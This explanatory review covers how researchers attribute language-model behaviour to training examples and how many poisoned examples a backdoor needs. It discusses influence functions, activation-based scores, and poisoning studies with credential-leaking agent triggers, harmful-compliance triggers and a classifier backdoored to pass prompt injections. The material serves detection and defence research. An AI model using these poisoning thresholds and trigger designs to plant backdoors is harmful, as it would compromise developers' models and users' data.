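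Removing an example can change the other training batches even when the seed is held constant. If every later example moves up one place to fill the gap, all the later batches change. *LoRIF* avoided this in its leave-one-out test by removing the chosen example from its batch, which shrank from eight examples to seven, and leaving the other batches unchanged.

### How many runs one example would take

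Suppose that a model fine-tuned on 5,900 pieces of bad advice has a misalignment rate of 45%, that the starting model's rate is zero, and that every example contributes an equal, independent share. Each share is then

$$\frac{45}{5900} \approx 0.0076 \text{ percentage points}$$

Each run produces 440 scored answers. If the answers are independent, the standard error of one run's rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45\times 0.55}{440}} \approx 2.4 \text{ percentage points}$$

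which is about 310 times the effect of one example. With n runs on the full data and n runs without the example, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 2.4 × √(2/n) points. For one share to equal two standard errors, n must be about 770,000 in each arm.

The real number would almost certainly be higher, because the calculation assumes that all models trained on the same data have the same underlying rate. If that rate varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, the required number would double. Two standard errors is also a lenient threshold, since a true effect of exactly that size would meet it only about half the time.

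Removing groups of examples takes far fewer runs, because the number needed falls with the square of the group's size. Under the same assumptions, removing 59 examples would take about 220 runs per arm. With the 12 runs per condition that Paulo and colleagues used, the smallest detectable group would be about 250 examples, or 4% of the data. When they removed a random fifth of the data, the rate barely moved instead of falling by the expected nine points, so the assumption that examples contribute equally and independently does not hold for that dataset. If the remaining examples can compensate for the missing ones, removing a single example probably changes the rate by even less than 0.0076 points.

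### One passage in one batch

Researchers can get much closer to isolating the effect of a single example if they control all the randomness and measure something more sensitive than a behaviour rate. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) did this for pre-training. They trained 32 124M-parameter GPT-2 models from scratch on about 2.5 billion tokens of web text, using eight seeds and four conditions.

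For each seed, Speck and Shepard trained four models. For three of them, they replaced one row of one batch at step 200 of 9,536, and they trained the fourth on the unaltered data. A batch had 256 rows of 1,024 tokens each, and the new row contained a 194-token passage. One passage described Jimmie Nicol, the drummer who stood in for Ringo Starr on a Beatles tour in 1964 and whose full name appears four times in the training data. Another described an invented Beatles pianist, Gizmo Harrington, and the third was random characters. The four models had identical weights until step 200, which they confirmed by comparing digital fingerprints of the weights.

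They then measured the advantage that a model which had seen a passage had in predicting it over a model that had seen the other piece of prose. Fifty steps after the change, this advantage was 0.039 nats for the passage about the invented pianist and 0.044 for the one about the real drummer. A nat is a unit of log probability, and an advantage of 0.04 nats means giving each token about 4% more probability on average. The advantage appeared in all eight seeds for both passages. A model can therefore learn measurably from seeing one passage once.

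By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect the advantage for either passage. The estimates were +0.0095 nats for the pianist and −0.0093 for the drummer, neither distinguishable from zero. The strength of this evidence for forgetting depends on the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest effect that the experiment would detect 80% of the time. It was 0.025 nats for the pianist, so the experiment would probably have detected an advantage that had stayed at 0.039. For the drummer it was 0.079, nearly twice the original advantage, so the experiment could easily have missed that advantage even if it had not faded at all. The evidence for forgetting therefore comes mainly from the passage about the pianist.

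Replacing the row did have a lasting effect on the weights. At the end of training, the distance between an altered model and its twin was 44% of the distance between two models with different seeds. This distance was nearly the same for both pieces of prose and for the random characters, so it depended almost not at all on what the row had contained. Any small change early in training seems to change the path the weights take.

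That drift could have produced a false result. When Speck and Shepard compared altered models with their unaltered twins instead of with each other, the largest difference at the end was a statistically significant 0.052 nats, on a passage the altered models had never seen. Comparing two altered models cancels the drift they share, much as a random-removal control cancels the effects of deleting data in general. Using the same seed for both does not necessarily make the comparison more precise. Matching the seeds removed almost none of the variation in another measure, how far the loss rises along a straight line between two models' weights.

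The experiment concerns one passage of ordinary text early in pre-training, followed by more than 9,000 training steps, and it did not involve a backdoor. Fine-tuning may last only a few hundred steps, which leaves less time for forgetting, and a poisoned dataset usually contains many examples of the same behaviour. Speck and Shepard also chose the passage measurements after seeing the results of their planned analyses, so the finding needs replication. It does establish that the measured effect of an example can depend on the point in training at which it is measured.

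### Ten examples for each planted fact

Some behaviours respond to much smaller deletions than the bad-advice calculation would suggest. For *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for methods that score training examples, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) planted false facts in a fine-tuning set. They chose 20 common answers, such as Italy or Microsoft, and replaced each with a particular wrong one in half of the training examples where it appeared. Italy, for instance, was replaced with Canada. With 3,000 unrelated facts added, the set had 5,473 examples, including roughly 60 false ones for each of the 20 answers.

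The models applied these substitutions to new questions. For example, a model might answer Canada when asked where Pietro Ferrero, an Italian, had died. Jiao and colleagues collected the test questions that a model answered with the planted error in all five rounds, so the false-answer rate on these questions started at 100%. They then removed the ten top-ranked training examples for each planted fact and retrained the models. Across three models and seven ranking methods, the false-answer rate fell to between 1% and 32.5%.

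If each of the 60 false examples contributed equally, removing ten should have cut the rate by about a sixth. The much larger fall suggests that the behaviour depended heavily on a few examples, but part of the fall may be an artefact. The experiment had no control that removed random examples. The test questions were also ones that a particular trained model always got wrong, so a model retrained on the full data would probably have got some of them right. This is a serious concern for the smallest model, Pythia 1B, which gave the planted answer to only 9% of all validation questions, but less so for Llama 3.1 8B, which gave it to 44%.

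Retraining results can be erratic, as another check in the same benchmark shows. Llama 3.1 8B fully complied with 60% of a set of harmful requests after fine-tuning on 10,000 ordinary conversations and 70 unsafe ones, and with 56% after fine-tuning without the unsafe ones. When Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 examples that one similarity-based method ranked as most unsafe and retrained the model, compliance rose to 74%. They averaged over repeated rounds of answers, which does not reduce variation between training runs.

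The best evidence in the planted-fact experiment is a comparison between rankings used to remove equal numbers of examples. On Llama 3.1 8B, the false-answer rate was 1% when examples were ranked by the angle between gradients, and 32.5% when the ranking also counted the length of the gradients. The test questions were the same, so either the choice of examples made a large difference or the two training runs differed by an unusual amount. The choice of examples could plausibly matter this much because half of the examples for each fact still taught the true answer. When true and false examples are evenly matched, removing ten of the most effective false ones could be enough to make the model give the true answer again.

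## Estimating an example's influence without retraining

Testing every example by retraining would take hundreds of thousands of runs, so researchers usually score the examples using one trained model. Some scores use gradients to estimate how each example changed the model's weights. Others measure properties of the example, using either its text or its *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally while processing it.

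### The influence function

Statisticians have used influence functions since the 1970s to estimate how much one data point affects a result, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. An influence function estimates how the trained model would change if one example counted very slightly more in training, rather than if it were removed.

Let θ be the model's weights and L(z, θ) its loss on an example z, which is high when the model gives the example's response a low probability. Suppose training has found the θ that minimises the average loss over N examples. If we add ε times the loss on z to that average, the minimum moves. The gradient must be zero at the new minimum too, and for a small ε this means that the weights change by

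$$\Delta\theta \approx -\,\varepsilon\, H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how the loss curves in each direction. If f(θ) measures the behaviour, the influence of z is the rate at which f changes as ε grows:

$$I(z) = -\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. The negative example gradient, −∇L(z, θ), is the direction in which training on z moves the weights. The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the data by shrinking this movement in directions where the average loss rises steeply and enlarging it where the loss is nearly flat. The behaviour gradient ∇f(θ) then converts the movement into a change in behaviour. A positive score means that counting z more would strengthen the behaviour. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/N, so the predicted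 change in f is −I(z)/N.

In a model with two weights, the loss might have a curvature of 10 along the first and 1 along the second. If an example pushes both weights by 1, dividing by the curvature gives an adjusted push of (0.1, 1). If the behaviour depends only on the first weight, with a gradient of (1, 0), the example's influence is 0.1, compared with 1 without the Hessian.

Researchers use the log-probability of chosen answers as f instead of the behaviour rate, because f has to change smoothly with the weights and a judge's verdicts do not. Paulo and colleagues weighted each answer's gradient by how far its judge score was above or below the average for the same question. Aligned and misaligned answers therefore count in opposite directions, and features that all the answers share, such as being in English, cancel out.

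### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights. For a single 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, that is about 281 trillion entries, which makes the Hessian too large to store or invert. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) made the calculation feasible for large language models with an approximation called EK-FAC.

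EK-FAC relies on the structure of a network's layers. A linear layer multiplies its input a by a weight matrix W. If δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the gradient with respect to W is the product δaᵀ. The approximation assumes that the statistics of a and δ can be separated, so that the layer's part of the Hessian becomes

$$H_W \approx A\otimes S,\qquad A=\mathbb{E}[aa^{\top}],\quad S=\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^{\top}]$$

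Here ⊗ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. The inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so inverting the matrix above only requires inverting two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns each. This method is called K-FAC. EK-FAC keeps the directions that A and S define but remeasures the curvature along each one using actual gradients. Both usually ignore interactions between layers.

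A cheaper method leaves out the Hessian altogether and measures the angle between the two gradients:

$$-\,\frac{\nabla f(\theta)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta)}{\lVert\nabla f(\theta)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla L(z,\theta)\rVert}$$

Gradient cosine similarity is the dot product of two gradients divided by the product of their lengths. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) show in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* that short responses tend to have long gradients, so without this division they could dominate the ranking.

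Ignoring the curvature may make little difference when the fine-tuning data is narrow. Paulo and colleagues removed either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring fifth of each of three bad-advice datasets and retrained. The gap in misalignment between the two resulting models was only slightly larger when they scored examples with EK-FAC than with cosine similarity. They used cosine similarity for most of their other models because it was much faster.

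### From a test answer to a direction

An influence function calculated for one answer can reflect parts of the answer that have nothing to do with the behaviour. Kowal and colleagues asked a misaligned model about revenge, and it recommended a black-market weapon while mentioning identity checks and free-speech laws. The groups of training examples with the most influence on this answer were about topics such as legal terms, tax relief and food.

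Their alternative, Concept Influence, replaces the answer with a direction in activation space. Let a(x) be the activations at one layer for an input x, and let v be a direction that corresponds to a trait such as "evil". One way to find v is to subtract the average activations for ordinary text from those for text with the trait. The product vᵀa(x) then measures how strongly the trait is present, and its gradient takes the place of the behaviour gradient:

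$$I_v(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta\!\left[v^{\top}a(x_{\text{test}})\right]^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

Kowal and colleagues omit the minus sign here. Keeping it means that a positive score still marks an example that strengthens the trait.

They derive two faster scores from this formula. By the chain rule, each gradient equals a Jacobian, a matrix J that describes how the activations respond to the weights, multiplied by a gradient with respect to the activations. For the trait, that second gradient is just v. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix gives

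$$I_v(z) \approx -\,v^{\top} J_{\text{test}}\,J_z^{\top}\,\nabla_a L(z)$$

Replacing the product of the two Jacobians with the identity as well leaves

$$I_v(z) \approx -\,v^{\top}\nabla_a L(z)$$

The test prompt has now dropped out, because it affected only J_test. What remains asks how far the activations would have to move along v to make the training response more likely. Kowal and colleagues approximate that movement by comparing the activations for the training response y with those for y′, the response that the model gives before fine-tuning:

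$$v^{\top}\left[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\right]$$

This is the *projection difference*. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced it in 2025 for use with persona vectors, which are directions in activation space that correspond to character traits. The *vector filter*, vᵀa(x, y), leaves out y′, so it doesn't require generating a new response.

| Score | What it computes for each training example | Time for 1,000 examples |
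|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Gradient with respect to the weights | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | Gradient with respect to the weights | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | A new response, and activations for both responses | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | Activations for the training response | 57 seconds |

These times exclude computing the inverse Hessian, so the first two methods take longer in total. If time grows in proportion to the data, scoring 6,000 examples would take almost two hours with an influence function and about six minutes with the vector filter.

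The derivation shows how the scores are related but gives little reason to expect them to agree. In a real network, the product of the Jacobians can be far from the identity, and the last step is a rough analogy between a gradient and a difference. Although influence functions and Concept Influence differ only in the behaviour gradient, Kowal and colleagues found that their scores had correlations of only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets tested.

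### A projection difference in two dimensions

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show how the projection difference and the vector filter can disagree. Let v = (0.6, 0.8) be the direction for reckless advice. One training example is a question about worn brakes with a response that says to keep driving. Its activations are (3, 4), and those for the model's own, careful response are (1, 0.5). The two projections are

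$$0.6\times3+0.8\times4=5.0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.6\times1+0.8\times0.5=1.0$$

so the projection difference is 4.0. The other example is a request for a scene in a crime novel. The training response has activations of (5, 5), which give a projection of 7.0, and the model's own scene has activations of (5, 4.5), which give 6.6. The projection difference is only 0.4.

The vector filter ranks the crime scene first, with a score of 7.0 against 5.0, even though the model already writes such scenes and would learn little from this one. The projection difference ranks the brake advice first because that response differs much more from what the model would have written.

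The vector filter is also less reliable when harmful training data do not look harmful. Kowal and colleagues report that it sometimes failed completely on a dataset of wrong answers to school maths problems, whose text has no obvious connection with evil.

### Probes and language-model judges

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. Researchers give it examples with and without some property, and a common kind, logistic regression, learns a direction w and an offset b such that

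$$P(\text{property}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^{\top}a(x)+b)}}$$

Ranking examples by this probability gives the same order as ranking them by wᵀa(x), so this kind of probe is a vector filter with a direction learned from labels.

A language-model judge rates each training example from its text. Paulo and colleagues used WildGuard, a model that classifies requests and responses as safe or unsafe. It labelled all of their bad advice unsafe, so they ranked the examples by the probability it gave that label.

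Neither kind of score estimates how training on an example would change the model. When Paulo and colleagues mixed equal amounts of good and bad advice, WildGuard ranked a random piece of bad advice above a random piece of good advice 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.71% for EK-FAC. Yet when they retrained on the filtered data, filtering with EK-FAC changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering with WildGuard. Some of the bad advice evidently affected the model more than the rest, and EK-FAC detected part of that difference.

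Probes and judges may do worse on broad behaviours. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Lee, Rosser and colleagues (2026) used logistic-regression probes and had Gemini 3 Flash read each training document. On a varied fine-tuning dataset, filtering often worked worse than removing examples at random, across several families of scores.

### What an influence function approximates

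The influence function's derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. These assumptions hold for some simple models, such as logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Language model training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, and the models have so many weights that the loss is flat or curves downwards in some directions. The Hessian may then have no inverse.

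Doubts about influence functions in neural networks are therefore several years old. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that the scores often match leave-one-out retraining poorly. They match the solution to a different problem much better. Starting from the trained weights θₛ, this problem looks for the θ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta,\theta_s)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_s\rVert^2+\varepsilon L(z,\theta)$$

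The first term penalises changes in the model's outputs on the training examples, the second penalises changes in its weights, and the third alters how well the model fits z. In practice, researchers replace the Hessian with the damped Gauss–Newton matrix, a related matrix that always has an inverse. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that with this replacement the formula gives the exact influence for the problem above.

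The score describes how the finished model would shift if someone adjusted its fit to one example and kept everything else nearly the same. A model that never trained on the example may be very different from that shifted model. The original formula still has a poor reputation, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, attributes its weak results to assumptions that rarely hold in practice.

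### Adding up the scores

Researchers usually score a group by adding its members' influences, which assumes that each example's effect does not depend on the others. In the redundant and paired toy datasets, giving one example slightly less weight changes nothing, so even a perfectly computed influence function would give every example a score of zero and show neither the redundancy nor the interaction.

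Redundancy in real datasets is usually less extreme, but the scores are still misleading. *Simfluence* (2023) points out that influence functions divide the credit among redundant examples, so a hundred examples that teach something essential can each rank below one that teaches something minor but unique.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for pairs of examples. Let dᵢ = H⁻¹∇L(zᵢ, θ)/N be the predicted change in the weights when example zᵢ is removed, and let C be the matrix of second derivatives of f, which describes the curvature of the behaviour measure. The estimated effect of removing a group S is then

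$$\sum_{i\in S}\nabla f(\theta)\cdot d_i\;+\;\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S} d_i^{\top}C\,d_j$$

The first part is the usual sum of influences, and the second adds a product for every pair of examples. Heo and colleagues tested the sum with and without the second part against retraining, using groups of similar examples on six combinations of small models and datasets. The sum alone ranked the groups well in some cases and hardly better than chance in others. Adding the second part improved the rank correlation in all six, by up to 0.67.

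The same problem affects large models. When Heo and colleagues used summed influence to choose 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples for fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, the model averaged 57.3 over seven tasks, compared with 63.0 for a random choice and 66.9 with the pair term. It did especially badly on grade-school maths, scoring 19% against 47% for random selection. They attribute such failures to choosing many similar examples. This is a serious fault when assembling useful training data but may matter less when looking for a backdoor, where the aim is to find near-identical examples.

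The pair term would not improve the estimate for the redundant toy dataset. The behaviour there is constant until 251 poisoned examples are removed, so the curvature around the full dataset is also zero.

### Checking scores against known sources

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions find the training text that retraining has already shown to be the source of a behaviour. They pre-trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. They kept the test questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, and looked for the removed sentences among the ten with the highest influence scores.

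One pattern involved words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation. The largest model preferred the correct sentence in 86% of test pairs, but in only 54% after filtering, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Facts were harder to isolate, as filtering lowered accuracy only from 18.8% to 15.1% on facts with enough support in the 5.6-billion-token corpus.

The scores varied widely in how well they found the removed sentences. With the best method for each pattern, the removed sentences made up as much as 86% of the top ten for sentences such as "There are few cars", about half for words like "anymore", and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, they made up at most 35%. K-FAC was the most consistent method and gradient similarity was the weakest. Keyword search found the reflexives perfectly, so a score that needs more computation is not always better than a simple one.

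Many of the other high-scoring sentences were indirectly relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two things the fact connected, such as Paris without France. Some of these sentences may really have influenced what the model learned. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an experiment by William Dai and colleagues in which removing influential sentences that lacked the target pattern lowered accuracy more than removing random ones.

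Sindlinger and colleagues used a single seed. They also chose patterns that seemed likely to depend on specific sentences, which should favour methods that score examples one at a time. A persona with no identifiable set of source examples would be a harder test.

### Deleting influential examples or rewriting them

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied influence scores for fine-tuning data using one behaviour, declining to answer unanswerable questions. For each of four models with one to seven billion parameters, they scored 64,000 examples with EK-FAC and selected the 1,600 that should most encourage the behaviour and the 1,600 that should most discourage it. To test the scores, they retrained each model after deleting one of these sets, counting it twice, or replacing its responses.

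Deleting examples and counting them twice are closest to what an influence function describes, but neither worked reliably better than doing the same to random examples. Some changes moved the behaviour in the wrong direction, and varying the number of examples or their weight produced no consistent pattern.

Rewriting responses had much larger effects. The 7B model originally declined 46.9% of the unanswerable questions. Replacing the responses in 1,600 random examples with statements that the question could not be answered raised this to 50.2%. The same replacement raised it to 59.7% for examples scored as encouraging declining and to 63.3% for those scored as discouraging it. Influence scores were therefore useful for finding prompts where a different response would matter, even though deleting the original responses made little difference.

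Luo and colleagues used a probe to select the examples whose activations most strongly indicated an unanswerable question. Rewriting these examples to encourage answering worked about as well as rewriting examples selected by influence scores, but rewriting them to encourage declining worked much less well. Many of the original responses were probably refusals already, which left little to change.

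The pattern partly carried over to refusing harmful requests. On HarmBench, a set of such requests, the unmodified 7B model had a safety score of 0.841. Deleting the examples that supposedly encouraged refusal lowered it to 0.825, but deleting random examples lowered it more, to 0.806. Replacing the responses with offers to comply lowered the score to 0.416 for the influential examples and 0.631 for random ones. On a set of jailbreak prompts, however, the same replacement gave almost equal scores of 0.334 and 0.346, so influence scores did not always select better examples to rewrite than random selection did.

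Deletion could have done so little because the 62,400 remaining examples made the deleted ones redundant, but Luo and colleagues did not test this directly. Paulo and colleagues got better results from targeted deletion than from random deletion, but they removed 20% of a narrow dataset, whereas Luo and colleagues removed 2.5% of a broad one. Influence scores may therefore be a better guide to what to delete when most of the data teach the same behaviour.

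### Tracing a planted backdoor

Li and colleagues developed *representation-gradient tracing*, which works with activations instead of weights. For each example, they join two vectors from one layer. The first is the activations at the end of the prompt, which describe the input. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the response, which describes how the activations should change to start producing the response. A training example's score is the cosine similarity between its joined vector and that of a test answer that shows the unwanted behaviour.

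The method was tested on a dataset of 5,000 ordinary instructions, 250 of which had the trigger "TY" added at the front and an insult inserted into the response. Three models with seven or eight billion parameters learned the backdoor, with attack success rates above 99%. Of the 250 examples the method ranked as most influential, at least 99.7% were poisoned. For seven gradient-based methods, the figure was between 4.2% and 7.7%, compared with 5% expected from random selection.

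Gradient methods can sometimes identify the training examples behind a backdoor. Kowal and colleagues trained a 33-million-parameter story-writing model to produce malicious text after a trigger, and identified internal features that appeared only after this training. They used those features as directions for Concept Influence and ranked the training examples to find the poisoned ones, without needing to know the trigger. The area under the precision–recall curve was 0.946 (1 is perfect). The choice of behaviour gradient may therefore matter more than whether a method uses gradients.

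The results of Li and colleagues are strong evidence that their method can retrieve poisoned examples, at least once an investigator has caught the model misbehaving, but weaker evidence about what caused the misbehaviour. Every poisoned prompt contained the same trigger as the test prompt, so the method could have succeeded by recognising the trigger without measuring how much each example contributed. Li and colleagues did not retrain the model without the retrieved examples. They also say that behaviour arising from many data points together needs further study. A developer with a perfect list of the 250 poisoned examples would still not know how many of them were needed to create the backdoor.

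## How many poisoned examples a backdoor needs

To find out how many poisoned examples a backdoor needs, researchers train separate models with different numbers of them. Several groups have done this for ordinary backdoors, in which each poisoned example pairs the trigger with the unwanted response. The number needed varies a great deal with the behaviour, the model and the training settings, but surprisingly little with the amount of clean data.

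### The number matters more than the share

Larger models usually train on more text, so a fixed number of poisoned documents makes up a smaller share of their data. If poisoning depended on that share, larger models would be harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by pre-training 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget well, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount.

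Souly and colleagues put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each training dataset, meant to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger. They measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

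Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. The data consisted of ordinary instructions, triggered harmful requests with harmful answers, and an equal number of untriggered harmful requests with refusals. Each model trained for one epoch, with five runs per setting. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack success rate (ASR). A formula fitted to the results is

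$$\text{ASR} = 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, reaching a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The exact formula deserves little weight, since Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data can produce a different one.

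The experiment also tested only one kind of extra clean data. The number of refusals always matched the number of poisoned examples, so the extra data was ordinary instructions that did not contradict the backdoor. Adding more refusals might have had a larger effect. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo a backdoor that made it answer in German, then trained it further on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples were enough to bring the attack success rate below 30%.

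### Thresholds in other fine-tuning studies

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied a more elaborate behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B as an agent, a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. When the trigger was present, the backdoored agent did the requested work and also issued a command that leaked the user's credentials. Across 161 training runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of benign ones from 795 to 3,181. The backdoor had an attack success rate of at least 90%, their threshold for counting it as installed, in 63 runs.

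No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when they were almost half of the data. Installation became common from about 1,000 examples. The share of poisoned data predicted installation less well. Runs with a 25–35% share installed the backdoor 22 times out of 48, but runs with a 35–45% share did so only 6 times out of 17. Count and share are hard to separate completely, because runs with more poisoned examples also tended to have a higher share of them, and larger datasets meant more training steps. The best evidence that count matters more is that no run below 750 succeeded, whatever the share.

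Neither 1,000 nor 2,000 poisoned examples guaranteed success. Four runs that differed only in random seed, each with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 benign examples, had success rates of 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%. Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples affects whether a backdoor is installed more than how strong it is once installed. This follows partly from their definition, which counts a backdoor as installed only if its success rate is at least 90%, so the strength of installed backdoors can't vary much.

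Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found a much lower threshold. Lelle fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B with LoRA to classify prompts as harmless or as prompt injections, which are attempts to override an AI system's instructions. The backdoor made the model label injections as harmless. The training data contained 546 clean examples and a varying number of poisoned ones. The attack success rate was at most 2% with up to 10 poisoned examples, then averaged 31% with 15, 56% with 19 and 92% with 23. The 7B version needed fewer, with a success rate of 58% after five and close to its maximum by 15.

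*The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) used poisoned examples that paired a triggered harmful request with the single word "Sure" and contained no harmful answers. With about 50 of them, Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters began nearly every triggered response with that word, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 10,000. They then gave harmful content in 60–80% of cases. GPT-3.5-turbo also learned to say "Sure" from about 50 examples, but almost always stopped after that word. The models therefore needed a similar number of examples to learn the trained response, but differed in how often harmful content followed it. When Tan and colleagues used only harmless prompts in training, the models needed about 150 poisoned examples to say "Sure" reliably.

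| Study | Model | Behaviour after the trigger | Poisoned examples needed | Standard of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pre-training | 600M to 13B parameters | Gibberish | More than 100, at most 250 | Perplexity rises by over 50 |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | Answers harmful requests | About 30, by the fitted formula | ASR of 80% |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | GPT-3.5-turbo | Answers in German | 50 to 90 | ASR above 80% |
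| Tan and colleagues | Llama 1B and 8B | Says "Sure" | About 50 | Nearly every response |
| Lelle | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gives a wrong label | 23 | Average ASR above 90% |
| Lelle | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gives a wrong label | 15 or fewer | ASR near its maximum |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Issues a hidden command | At least 750, often over 1,000 | ASR of at least 90% |

### Why the thresholds differ

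Some of the difference comes from training settings. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate for GPT-3.5-turbo to a sixteenth of its highest setting, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90. Lelle found that 25 poisoned examples gave a 53% success rate with rank-8 LoRA and 100% with rank 16. With a different trigger, 25 examples at rank 16 gave 79%.

The number of passes through the data also matters. Lelle trained models for 200 steps on batches of 16, using each example five or six times, whereas Tan and colleagues used a single pass. With repetitions counted, Lelle's 23 examples become about 130, more than Tan's 50. Repetition does not explain the high threshold in *SilentCall*, however, because training there took two passes, which raises the count from 750 to 1,500.

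That threshold more likely reflects the behaviour being taught. Choosing between two labels or saying one word is probably easier to learn than issuing a complete extra command alongside the correct one. None of these studies tested this by changing only the behaviour, and other results suggest that the order of difficulty varies between models. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports that a backdoor that caused misclassification succeeded almost every time on models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, but only 2–15% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B. The same 8B model was the most susceptible to a backdoor that removed refusals. A third backdoor, which changed the sentiment of responses, worked at 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters but failed at 7 and 70 billion.

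"Constant" means that the number of poisoned examples needed hardly changes as clean data is added, provided the behaviour, model and training settings are similar. It does not mean that 250 examples are enough for every backdoor. Also, not every behaviour has a sharp threshold. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) describes a backdoor that makes a model's written reasoning jump to a different problem. The frequency of single jumps rose almost linearly with the number of poisoned examples, reaching about 64%.

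A backdoor can also weaken during later training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a 4B model on 100 billion tokens that included 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that worked for Souly and colleagues. They then trained the model on clean data in several stages to make it an agent. The agent had 32 attempts at each prompt containing the trigger, and it ran the attacker's command at least once on 1.4% of these prompts. With about 500,000 poisoned documents, this rose to 20%. Each figure comes from a single run, and running a command is more complex than writing gibberish, the behaviour Souly and colleagues tested, so later training may not explain the whole difference between the two results.

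Model size also mattered. When Hu and colleagues used a different trigger and the larger amount of poison, the backdoor's success rate rose from 13% in a 0.6B model to 52% at 1.7B and 93% at 4B. All three models trained on the same amount of text, so neither the number nor the share of poisoned documents can explain the increase.

Even when clean data does not prevent a model from learning the unwanted behaviour, it can affect whether the behaviour is limited to triggered prompts. In *SilentCall*, 31 of 36 installed backdoors fired on at most 2% of untriggered prompts when there were at least as many benign examples as poisoned ones. When poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones, only 7 of 27 did so. Without enough benign examples, many models learned to issue the malicious command but also issued it without the trigger. Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean examples sometimes strengthened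 a backdoor, so its strength cannot depend only on the number of poisoned examples.

### Above and below the threshold

When a dataset has more poisoned examples than the backdoor needs, each one is redundant, as in the toy dataset with a threshold of 750. Pallakonda and colleagues trained a control model on only the benign examples, and it never issued the malicious command in 1,000 triggered tests. The model that also trained on 3,181 poisoned examples issued it in 99.6% of them. The poisoned examples were therefore necessary as a group, but removing one would leave 3,180, and there is little reason to expect a measurable change.

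The formula from Souly and colleagues predicts that removing one of the 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of 10,000 would lower the attack success rate by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point.

Near the threshold, a single example can have a much larger effect. In Lelle's experiment with the 1.5B model, the average success rate rose from 39% with 17 poisoned examples to 73% with 20, or about 11 points per example. The same example could therefore look important in a dataset with 20 poisoned examples and irrelevant in one with 50. The success rate with 20 poisoned examples had a standard deviation of 17 points between runs. If that variation is typical, detecting an 11-point difference at two standard errors would take about 20 runs with the example and 20 without it.

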